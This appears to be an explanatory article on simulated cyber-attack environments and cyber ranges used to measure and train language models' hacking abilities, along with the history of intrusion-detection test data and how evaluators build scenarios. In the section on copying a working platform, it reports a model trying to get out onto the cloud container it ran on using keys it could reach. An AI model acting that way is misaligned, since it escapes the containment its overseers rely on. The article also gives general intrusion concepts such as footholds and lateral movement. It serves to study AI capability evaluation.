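# Realistic Cyber-Attack Environments for Training and Evaluating Language Models

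## What a simulated attack environment is

A simulated attack environment is a contained computer system or network in which a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, attempts a cyber-attack. Researchers use these environments to measure how well a model can attack, and sometimes to train it, without putting real systems at risk. The smallest consist of one program with one known flaw, while the largest, called cyber ranges, reproduce a company's network with twenty or more machines. Armed forces and security teams used the term for their own practice networks long before language models could carry out attacks.

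### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A host is one machine on a network, either a physical computer or a virtual one running inside another. Organisations usually divide their networks into segments, or subnets, and place firewalls between them so that, for example, someone on the visitors' wifi cannot reach the payroll database. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Most publicly known software flaws have a numbered entry in a public catalogue called CVE. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet learned of or fixed.

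An attacker's first access inside a network is called a foothold. It often comes with little privilege, so the attacker can read some files and run some programs but cannot change the system itself. Attackers therefore try to gain administrator privileges (called "root" on Linux machines). They also try to move from the first host to others on the same network, which is called lateral movement. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical intrusion in which the attacker finds a web server exposed to the internet, gains a foothold through a flaw in it, becomes root on that server, and then moves through internal application and database servers until they control the whole cluster.

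A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a harness, which is a program that runs the commands the model writes, gives it the results, keeps a record of what has happened and repeats the cycle. Evaluators often use harnesses that AI companies built for programming, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt.

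The token budget affects results a good deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress on small tasks and up to 100 million on its ranges. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, performance on the ranges would probably keep improving with more than 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money or time might therefore succeed where a tested model failed. The runs cost little compared with professional security work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at roughly $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

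### One run, from deployment to reset

One example is AgentCyberRange, a fully public environment that Liu and colleagues built at Fudan University. It contains 15 real web applications with a total of 110 vulnerabilities, and 8 company-like networks with a total of 156 internal hosts. A companion program called CAGE runs models against these targets.

A run begins when CAGE starts a fresh, isolated copy of the target and waits until its services are ready. It gives the model a separate attacking machine with the tools of Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and short instructions for using them. Then the model receives its objective and starting point. In the hardest setting for network targets, the model starts with a single address and must compromise as much as it can. Easier settings also provide a map of the network or name its vulnerabilities.

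How much the model is told at the start makes a large difference. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, running in Codex, completed 31.7% of the network tasks when given only the address and 46.3% when given the most concrete hints. On the web applications, the same change raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0%. Two evaluations with the same reported success rate may therefore have given the model quite different information. Models in AISI's Zero Energy range receive little. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they had a machine with network access and one objective, but no login details for the target's domain.

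The model then issues commands through its tools and reads the output. Liu and colleagues allow 500 steps for a network and 150 for a web application, with a two-hour limit in both cases. A model may also stop early if it assesses the task as complete. CAGE logs the whole exchange.

A separate program, the verifier, checks whether the attack succeeded by looking for evidence in the environment rather than relying on the model's judgment. If the model reports a flaw that exposes a database, the verifier checks whether the attack can read out a random string that the model could not have guessed. On the networks, it checks each host for a marker file, which must be in an administrator-only folder if the task requires full control. CAGE also records why the run ended, so that a crashed server or a failed login to the model's provider is not mistaken for a lack of skill. Finally, it restores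 the target so that the next run starts from the same state.

A single run is weak evidence of what a model can do, because the same model can act very differently on the same task. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 attacked a messaging server with a standard tool and failed; in another, it wrote its own exploit and took over the host. Its score of 31.7% is an average over three attempts, and rises to 43.9% if a task counts as solved when any of the three succeeds. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to continue in 12 trials on safety grounds, and Liu and colleagues left those trials out of its score. That seems right for estimating what a model is able to do, but would be wrong for estimating what an ordinary user could get it to do.

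### Puzzles, single flaws and whole networks

The oldest hands-on test is the capture-the-flag challenge, which comes from hacking competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the institute's early experience, describes the set-up. The player connects to a vulnerable server on which the designers have hidden a string, the flag, and scores by returning it. Grading only requires comparing two strings. Public competitions also provide a human baseline, since hundreds of people have tried the same puzzle and the organisers know how long the first solution took. But players like to publish their solutions, so the answers are effectively available online. AISI had commissioned its own puzzles even before it began adapting public ones, because it thought it knew better than competition organisers which risks it wanted to model.

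Success on such a challenge shows that a model can find and exploit one kind of weakness, but it shows little about attacks on organisations. Ghanem lists what the usual challenges leave out. Nearly all of them run on Linux, whereas company networks are full of Windows machines. The target is at most a handful of containers (roughly, lightweight virtual machines) that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals everything. There are hardly any false leads, and nobody is watching for intruders. Ghanem attributes these faults to habit and the format's origins, and grants that a designer could fix each of them within the format. Much of real intrusion work is also tedious, which makes it a poor fit for a competition even though it is useful to measure.

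A single-vulnerability task replaces the puzzle with real software. ExploitBench, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tests whether a model can develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability. This is better evidence of technical depth because people use the software being attacked. But the evaluator has already found the vulnerability, and the test ends before the model has to do any of an intruder's work inside a network. Known flaws also come with public descriptions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did far better on these than its predecessor,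 so memory probably doesn't explain most of its skill.

A multi-host range tests whether a model can use the results of one successful attack to carry out the next. On one network in AgentCyberRange, the intended path was to take over a company wiki, use login details stored there to enter a code repository, and then exploit a flaw in another application. Models took over the wiki server but did not search it properly, and never reached the repository or the other application. They would have passed a single-vulnerability task built on the same wiki flaw.

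Ranges have a weakness too, because a model that gets stuck at one step of the chain isn't tested on the steps after it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that when Anthropic's model first failed a range built around industrial equipment, the result showed almost nothing about its skill with such equipment, because it had stalled in the ordinary office systems that came first. The reason for a stall can also be unclear. AISI notes that the model may lack the technical skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. Small tasks separate these possibilities much better, and there can be many more of them. AISI had 96 in July 2026.

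### Why evaluators moved to ranges

AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, describe similar histories of cyber evaluation. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a progression from multiple-choice questions to competition puzzles, then to tasks that isolate one capability, and then to scenarios in which the model has to chain several. AISI started by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, and then to ranges.

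AISI started moving to ranges because it doubted that puzzles represented the attacks it cared about, and the dates suggest it did so before models had beaten its existing tests. Ghanem gave his talk in February 2025, and AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April of that year.

Saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test can no longer distinguish between them, made the move urgent a year later. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding on 73% of the expert-level tasks. In May, AISI reported that even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in its small-task suite, which take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI keeps the cap partly because scores without it are too high to calculate a trend. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios'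 *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that the company's agents had passed every public benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it already considered those benchmarks useless. Slater sells AI-run attack testing and has an interest in saying so, but AISI's figures are consistent with his account.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* allows a direct comparison, because the company gave two successive OpenAI models tests of several sizes.

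| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Small tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Small tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real products with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 solved | 86 of 226 solved |

In two of the three areas, scores on the small tasks are already too high to show that a newer model is better, while scores on the scenarios still double. The evasion tasks are just as small, but the newer model fails about half of them, so a short test can remain hard if it covers something models are bad at. Larger tests don't stay hard for long either. Irregular described its multi-stage scenarios as wholly unsolved when it introduced them, but GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios in Irregular's benchmark. AISI's *GPT-6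 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards disabled, had solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run.

### Who builds them, and what for

Building a range takes people who know how to run a corporate network and how to break into one, so government institutes tend to hire outside help. AISI credits the American firm SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in its research. SpecterOps also offers hosted networks, both ready-made and custom, to other evaluators through *Cyber Ranges for AI*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design of Zero Energy. At Fudan, six security specialists, each with more than five years' experience, helped build AgentCyberRange. AI companies run their own tests and also pay outside firms such as Irregular.

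Some of this work informs decisions about whether to release a model. OpenAI's written "Critical" threshold covers models that can, without human direction, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed this threshold. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The evidence it described came from exploit benchmarks and expert-led trials against a hardened browser and operating system, not from a multi-host range.

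Forecasts also still rely on the small tests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete reliably, measured by how long human experts take, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI publishes such estimates to help governments prepare. It bases them on its suite of small tasks because it had only two ranges in May 2026, too few to support a trend.

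Defenders can use the logs of a run, whatever its score, to see what an AI attacker's behaviour looks like from inside the network, and Ghanem expected AISI to turn such observations into advice on detecting it. Human defenders also train on ranges. The Ohio Cyber Range Institute at the University of Cincinnati hosted a four-day exercise in the summer of 2026 for the state's National Guard, public agencies and companies, according to Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026). Computer Weekly reports that the training company Sans was building a range with real industrial control equipment for 16 teams to defend in NATO's Locked Shields exercise.

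Ghanem's team looked at whether these training ranges could be used for evaluation. Many taught one vulnerability at a time, with few choices for the player and little to confuse them. Others suited the simpler AI systems of the early 2020s. Ghanem suspected that better ranges were scarce because the people who could build them were busy defending real networks, and thought that was probably the right use of their time.

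## Degrees of fidelity, from abstract models to real systems

Fidelity is how closely an environment matches the real systems it represents. An environment can copy one part of a real network exactly and leave out another, so calling the whole environment realistic or unrealistic rarely makes sense. The software can be real programs with real flaws, or a set of rules for how such programs respond. Firewalls can divide the network as they would in a company, or every machine may be able to reach every other. Attackers can start with no more access and information than real intruders would have, or with much more. Defences can be on or off. People may be working on the machines, creating traffic that an intruder can hide in, or the machines may have no users. An action can take as much time and use as many resources as it would in reality, or finish instantly and use almost none.

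One of Irregular's tests was faithful in only some of these respects. GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and used it to run its own code. The browser was real, but Irregular had switched off its sandbox, the barrier that confines code from web pages. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The result is good evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws in browser engines, but much weaker evidence that it can take over a computer through its browser.

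Which parts of an environment need to be realistic depends on the question being studied. According to Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), the company built CyberBattleSim, a simulator of attacks on company networks, to learn how a network's layout and configuration affect an intruder's movement through it. Microsoft left out network traffic because it judged traffic unnecessary for that purpose. But a simulator without traffic could not test programs that detect intruders by watching traffic. Poorly imitated traffic can also invalidate such a test, as researchers learned from two evaluations in the late 1990s.

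### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems, programs that watch computers and networks for signs of attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored the work. A useful detector has to catch attacks without raising many false alarms, because someone has to investigate every alarm. The laboratory therefore needed a lot of normal traffic as well as attacks.

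*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends* (Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, 1999) describes three ways the laboratory considered for getting realistic traffic. The first was to record a working Air Force base while attacking a few of its machines. This would have produced real traffic, but no base's director would want it done, and the recordings would have exposed private email and passwords. The second was to remove the private information from recorded traffic and then insert attacks, but the removal was very hard to do reliably, and the insertion might leave telltale traces. With both methods, the recordings might also contain real attacks that the laboratory would wrongly label as normal.

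So the laboratory synthesised everything. It measured which network services people on a base used, and how much, and then generated similar traffic on an isolated network. A few computers simulated thousands, and scripts imitated managers answering mail and programmers compiling code. In the 1999 round, the laboratory launched about 200 attacks of 58 kinds, mostly against four machines. Eight organisations entered 18 detectors. The best four caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to catch, with a limit of ten false alarms a day.

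McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that the laboratory had never shown that its traffic would set off false alarms as real traffic does. Real internet traffic contains a lot of damaged and odd-looking data, and McHugh found no sign that the designers had included any. The volume also looked too low. On four sampled days it averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second for a base with supposedly hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The network had no internal divisions, and the attacks targeted so few machines that a developer could have cut false alarms by setting a detector to ignore the rest. McHugh did not show that any of this had changed the results, but argued that the burden of proof was on the experimenters.

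In *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*, Haines, Rossey and Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory acknowledge several of these limits, including the simple network, the small number of victims and the low volume of traffic. They add that the evaluations were meant to compare technical approaches, not finished products. They also found the test network expensive to run. Attacks failed and machines crashed for reasons that were hard to predict, and cleaning up after an attack was more complex than they had expected.

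LARIAT was a software package that let other researchers run such tests in their own laboratories. The user chose how much traffic of each type to generate at each time of day, added target machines and scheduled attacks. After each attack, scripts checked for evidence that it had worked, undid its changes and ended any hung sessions, so that the next run would start from the same state. This made tests much easier to repeat and vary. But LARIAT generated its traffic with a more configurable version of the 1999 software, so it did not necessarily make the traffic more realistic.

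*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) presented evidence that the synthetic traffic had distorted results. Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector that "could not possibly work". It checked a single byte of the first packet of each incoming connection and raised an alarm if that byte had a value that had not appeared in training. The best version, which checked the third byte of the sender's internet address, caught 79 of 177 attacks with 43 false alarms, a result competitive with the top entries of 1999. The same detector caught no attacks after Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university department's server.

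One detector had worked because the synthetic traffic was too regular. In the attack-free weeks, incoming connections came from only 29 outside addresses, compared with 24,924 on the real server. Almost any new address therefore looked suspicious, even on a public web server, where most visitors are new. Another detector caught many attacks because a counter in the attackers' packets was one lower than in the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this happened because the laboratory had generated the attacks and the background on different physical machines, so the detector had in effect learned to recognise the laboratory's equipment.

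More serious detectors, including four that Mahoney and Chan had developed, had the same problem. The researchers counted a detection as legitimate if the feature that triggered the alarm had a sensible connection to the attack, a standard they admit is somewhat subjective.

| Detector | Legitimate detections, synthetic traffic | Legitimate detections, mixed traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PHAD | 31 of 51 | 19 of 23 |
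| ALAD | 16 of 47 | 10 of 12 |
| LERAD | 49 of 87 | 25 of 30 |
| NETAD | 61 of 128 | 27 of 41 |

Mixing in real traffic raised the share of detections that were legitimate, meaning that the detector had caught the attack for a valid reason. But the number of legitimate detections fell by around 40% to 55%, so the synthetic traffic had made these too easy as well. The real traffic came from one server, and the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Mahoney and Chan also expected the artefacts in the synthetic traffic to matter little for detectors that look for known patterns of particular attacks, so the same data could be adequate for testing one type of detector and misleading for another.

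Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues noted in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (2009) that researchers still widely used the data despite its known artefacts. One reason was probably the lack of alternatives, since public collections of real traffic usually omitted message contents to protect privacy.

### Abstract simulators

The DARPA network had real computers with real flaws, but an abstract simulator only models them. In CyberBattleSim, the network is a graph of nodes, and no exploit code runs. Each vulnerability is a rule that specifies where it applies, how likely an attack is to succeed and what the attacker gains, such as a password or control of the node. The attacker starts with one node and has three kinds of action: attacking locally, attacking another node and connecting to another node.

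This makes experiments fast and rather safe, since nobody can use an agent trained this way directly against a real network. It also makes the simulated world very small. On one sample network, the best strategy takes about 20 actions, and a person needs about 50 on the first attempt. An agent choosing at random had taken over much of the network after about 500. Microsoft points out that such erratic behaviour should quickly set off alarms on a real network. CyberBattleSim includes only a simple defender, which detects attacks with preset probabilities.

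CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, is more detailed. Its simulator tracks individual files and network connections, partly to stop attacks from succeeding where they would fail in reality. Standen, Lucas and colleagues designed it to run the same scenario as an emulation, with real operating systems and software on virtual machines (*CybORG*, 2021). They define every action twice, once as a change in the simulator's records and once as a command for a virtual machine. This let them check the simulator against the emulation, and some attackers trained in the simulator failed on the virtual machines. Outside researchers had less opportunity to make that check because the emulator was closed source, according to *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023).

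Any such simulator mainly reduces the variety of actions available to attackers and defenders. *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) notes that a real attacker may choose among more than ten ways of discovering what is on a network, while several simulators offer a single "network discovery" action. CybORG also lacks some of the actions open to human defenders, according to *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025).

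This is a serious loss for language models, because much of their skill lies in choosing tools, writing commands and interpreting the output. CyberBattleSim would represent GPT-5.5's two very different attempts on the messaging server in AgentCyberRange as the same action, with the same chance of success.

Simulators suit reinforcement learning better. In this method, a program learns by trial and error over a great many attempts, so speed matters, and resetting a simulator only means restoring some values in memory. CybORG is still the standard benchmark for research on autonomous cyber agents, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation, and Response Systems* (2026). In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) rewrote one CybORG scenario so that it ran up to 1,000 times faster when many copies ran in parallel.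 They also fixed several bugs in the original, which shows that a simulator's rules can be wrong as well as incomplete.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with the files it needs, but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on. The program inside is the real one, so a flaw in a web application behaves much as it would in use. Containers start in seconds, and the evaluator can reset one by deleting it and starting a new copy. This makes them good for testing attacks on a single application or a few connected ones. Because the kernel is shared, a container on a Linux computer can't run Windows, which rules out much of a typical company network. Containers are also a poor fit for testing attacks on the kernel, since the target would be the kernel of the evaluator's own computer.

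A virtual machine has its own kernel and can run almost any operating system, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. Li and colleagues used virtual machines to build a small network in their system CyGIL, with Windows and Linux computers, firewall rules between segments and a Windows server that controlled the accounts. The attacker was a reinforcement-learning agent that acted through CALDERA, a tool that human teams use in practice attacks.

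The agent took 7 to 20 days to learn the best strategy, depending on the learning algorithm. In a simulated version of the same task, three algorithms took 6 to 26 minutes on average. Li and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to carrying out real actions and resetting the network after each attempt. Such delays matter much less when evaluating a language model over a few attempts than when training an agent over thousands of steps.

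Li and colleagues generated their simulator from records of what the attacking agent saw before and after each action on the virtual machines, rather than writing its rules by hand. If an action in a given situation produced a certain result in three of ten recorded cases, the simulator produces that result with probability 0.3. This keeps much of the detail that hand-written rules lose, but only for what the records cover. When the agent tries something outside the records, the simulator usually responds as if nothing had changed. Ten days of random actions did not provide enough data for the agent to learn the best strategy. The records of a full training session did, but collecting them took about as long as training the agent directly on the virtual machines.

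Evaluators can speed up resets by saving a snapshot, a copy of a virtual machine's complete state, and returning to it after each run. CybORG's emulator can start from snapshots and run several copies of a network at once on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. DETERlab, an older security test bed that depends on local hardware, takes much longer to reset or rearrange, according to Standen and colleagues. Snapshots don't reduce the work of building the network, however. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) calls the effort of configuring and maintaining emulated scenarios a notable drawback of NASimEmu, a system that combines simulation with emulation. Virtual machines also reproduce only what their designers included, so they may miss the accidental mistakes found in real networks.

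### Real systems under fixed conditions

Irregular introduced FrontierCyber in June 2026 to try to keep such unplanned flaws in a repeatable test. It is the set of challenges on real products in Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The targets include physical phones and routers, as well as widely used software such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. Irregular doesn't tell the model where to look.

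In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, every model begins a given challenge with the same access, tools, information, budget and objective. The model chooses its own method and proves it succeeded by recovering a hidden flag. On a phone, for example, it might control an app with no special permissions and have to copy a file from the Downloads folder. Running these tests requires racks of devices, controlled network connections and a way to return each device to its starting state, which is much more work than restarting a container.

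The advantage of testing models on real systems is that a success can reveal a real danger. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in several release lines of a widely used database system, including the latest. A model can show the same skill in a range with planted flaws, but finding those flaws is of no use outside the test.

A drawback of using real systems is that Irregular doesn't know how hard its challenges are. A designer who plants an attack path knows that a solution exists and roughly what it takes, but a model may fail on a real phone either because it lacks skill or because no workable attack exists. Irregular therefore predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, how closely experts have already examined it and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into four difficulty bands and compares the predictions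 with models' results.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results give little reason to trust the three lower difficulty bands. Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard. Irregular acknowledges that individual predictions can be wrong and recommends judging models on the whole suite, but here the band averages are out of order too. The comparison between the two models doesn't depend on the bands, and Astra's lead is large in all three. The zeros in the Elite band are harder to interpret because some of those challenges may have no feasible solution.

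Real systems also change. A software update can remove a flaw, and publishing a flaw turns a test of discovery into a test of exploiting something already known. Irregular therefore records a snapshot of the entire benchmark, including software versions, settings and scoring rules. Even on the same snapshot, it does not consider a June run of one model comparable to a September run of another, because knowledge that became public in between could have made the challenges easier. To measure progress over a year, an evaluator would have to keep rerunning older models alongside new ones.

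### A copy of a working platform

AISI gave up more control when it tested models on a copy of its own AWS research platform, a two-week exercise described in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The copy was a staging environment, which engineers use to test changes before applying them to the working platform. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data or steal login details. The staging environment had the same defences as the working platform but contained no real data, and an attack on it could not disrupt anyone's work.

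The separation matters because models do not always stay inside a test. Slater of Armadin told Axios that the company had seen a model try to get out onto the cloud container it was running on, using keys it could access.

AISI tried several models and three methods. In the first, a model read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. This method was the easiest to set up and produced the most reports of serious problems, but experienced engineers found many of them exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Sorting through the reports took so long that this method required the most human time. In the second, a model explored the staging environment on its own. In the third, a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

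Both of the latter methods uncovered a flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. That total excludes the engineers' time and the cost of a platform AISI had already built for other purposes.

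This is strong evidence that models can find serious mistakes in a defended system that competent people built and use. It is much less suitable for ranking models. Nobody knows how many flaws all the models missed, and AISI has since fixed the ones they found, so a later model can't take the same test unless AISI restores the old configuration.

The exercise also tested AISI's real monitoring tools, which is not possible on most ranges. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment. Detection might be harder on the working platform, which probably has more users whose ordinary activity could hide an intruder's.

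## Turning observed attacks into test scenarios

A copy of a working platform already contains its engineers' mistakes, but designers who build a network from scratch have to choose the mistakes themselves and decide how far an intruder can get by exploiting them. Many start from past attacks rather than simply guess. The records of those attacks are incomplete, though, so designers have to invent part of any scenario based on them.

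### What the records contain

The most detailed record is usually an incident report, in which investigators reconstruct one attack on one organisation. It may explain how the intruders got in, which machines they reached and what they took, but it is less likely to describe the rest of the network, because companies consider such details sensitive. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one limit on the realism of its test networks. An incident report also follows the route that worked, since investigators have less reason to describe the intruders' dead ends. If the same attack failed elsewhere, there may be no report of it.

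Security companies combine evidence from many attacks into what they call threat intelligence. Google's subsidiary Mandiant, for example, compiles timelines and step-by-step reconstructions from its work helping organisations recover from breaches, monitoring clients' networks and studying particular groups of attackers. This covers far more attacks than one report, but it depends on who hired Mandiant and which attacks somebody noticed.

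Designers can also use lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes the best-known one. It helps designers choose flaws that matter in practice from the many thousands in the CVE catalogue. However, it doesn't describe what the attackers did after they got in, and it leaves out weaknesses without a CVE number, such as a password stored in a readable file.

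ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, describes attackers' behaviour rather than flaws. It has 14 tactics, which are goals such as gaining access or stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them, all based on observed attacks. Designers and defenders can use it to describe an attack in the same terms. But a list of techniques doesn't describe the network where the attack happened, so a designer can't learn from it which machine held the password or which firewall the attackers had to get past.

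AI companies can see what attackers ask their models to do, and have recently added records of their own. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK, covering all 14 tactics. Such records show which parts of an attack people want help with, but not what attackers do with other companies' models or without any model.

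### DeepMind's search for the costly stages

Google DeepMind used several of these records to decide which skills to test. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Not all of these were complete attacks, and the published examples are mostly requests for help with one part of an attack, such as looking up a known flaw or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive.

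The researchers added Mandiant's data and a public database of major incidents. They then looked for types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving up access
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system so that others can't use it
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communication between two parties
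- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- cross-site scripting, which makes a trusted web page run an attacker's code
- zero-day attacks

These types are coarse and overlap. Phishing is a way to gain access, malware is a tool and a zero-day is a kind of flaw, so a single intrusion could involve all three. The list also has gaps, since the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax began with a publicly known flaw that the company had not patched, which doesn't fit neatly under any of the seven types.

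DeepMind next asked which stages of an attack take human attackers the most work and money, reasoning that AI would change the threat most by sharply reducing what one of those stages requires. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI, to repeat 13 very damaging attacks. The attacks all dated from 2010 or later and included Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and Equifax. Each expert estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage of two attacks. Seven attacks received two estimates, and the other six received one, which a second expert reviewed.

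Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took up at least 10% of the resources for an attack. The stages come from the Cyber Kill Chain, a model published by the defence company Lockheed Martin.

| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
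| Weaponization (preparing malware or an exploit) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation (using the flaw) | 4 | 10% |
| Installation (securing lasting access) | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |

Some of these figures are fragile. SolarWinds alone raised the average cost of the last stage from $16,500 to $525,000, and no attack had more than two independent estimates. Preparation is probably expensive, since weaponization was a bottleneck in 9 of the 13 attacks, but the ranking of the cheaper stages could easily change with a different choice of attacks.

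DeepMind selected 50 unpublished challenges from the existing library of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, choosing ones that tested skills relevant to the bottlenecks. The recorded attacks influenced this selection but not the content of the challenges, and DeepMind did not build networks to reproduce the attacks.

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which DeepMind reported on in March 2025. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including only 1 of the 12 hard ones, with a limit of 30 commands for each challenge. It often got the syntax of commands wrong or kept trying small variations of a failed approach. It did best on operational security (avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible), with a success rate of 40%. Its success rate on exploiting vulnerabilities was only 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that operational security may have been easier because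 it required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

This pattern didn't hold in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra did far better at exploitation than at evasion on Irregular's small tasks. The comparison is rough because the 2025 and 2026 tasks may differ a lot in difficulty. Still, anyone who had used the 2025 results to rank attack skills by concern would have put exploitation near the bottom.

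Rodriguez and colleagues expect their framework to need updating. They compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, whose contents change as people buy different things. They also want to measure how much AI reduces the cost of each attack. However, their published test results are success rates, and a model can succeed at a task without making it much cheaper.

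### Attack trees

Irregular builds new environments around real incidents. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, its designers study an attack, identify the attackers' decisions and constraints, and turn these into an attack tree. The attacker's goal is the root of the tree, and the branches are different ways to reach it. Each step has conditions. To copy a customer database, for instance, an attacker might need a password, which they could find in a carelessly stored file or get by deceiving an employee.

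The designers then build a network that presents similar choices but has a new layout, so that a model can't just follow a published account of the incident. They add obstacles that might slow a real intruder, including monitoring tools, outdated systems and simulated employees, some warier than others.

An attack tree also lets Irregular test the same skills at several scales: a single step, a whole branch or a full campaign with several possible routes. If a model can do each step of a branch separately but fails when it has to do them in order, it probably has trouble planning or keeping track of its progress.

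The scenarios are weakest in the branches that the real attackers never took. An incident report is good evidence for one route, but designers have to judge what else would have worked and how hard it would have been. Outsiders can't check those judgments because Irregular keeps its scenarios private and does not name the incidents behind them. The secrecy is reasonable, since it is meant to keep the scenarios out of models' training data. But because of it, outsiders can't tell how closely the scenarios resemble real attacks, even when they can see from a higher score that a newer model is better.

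### Tests tied to ATT&CK

OCCULT, MITRE's framework for testing language models, takes its structure from ATT&CK. For each test, the designer specifies the attack skill covered, the amount of reasoning required and the model's role, such as giving advice or helping to run the operation. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2024) presents three examples.

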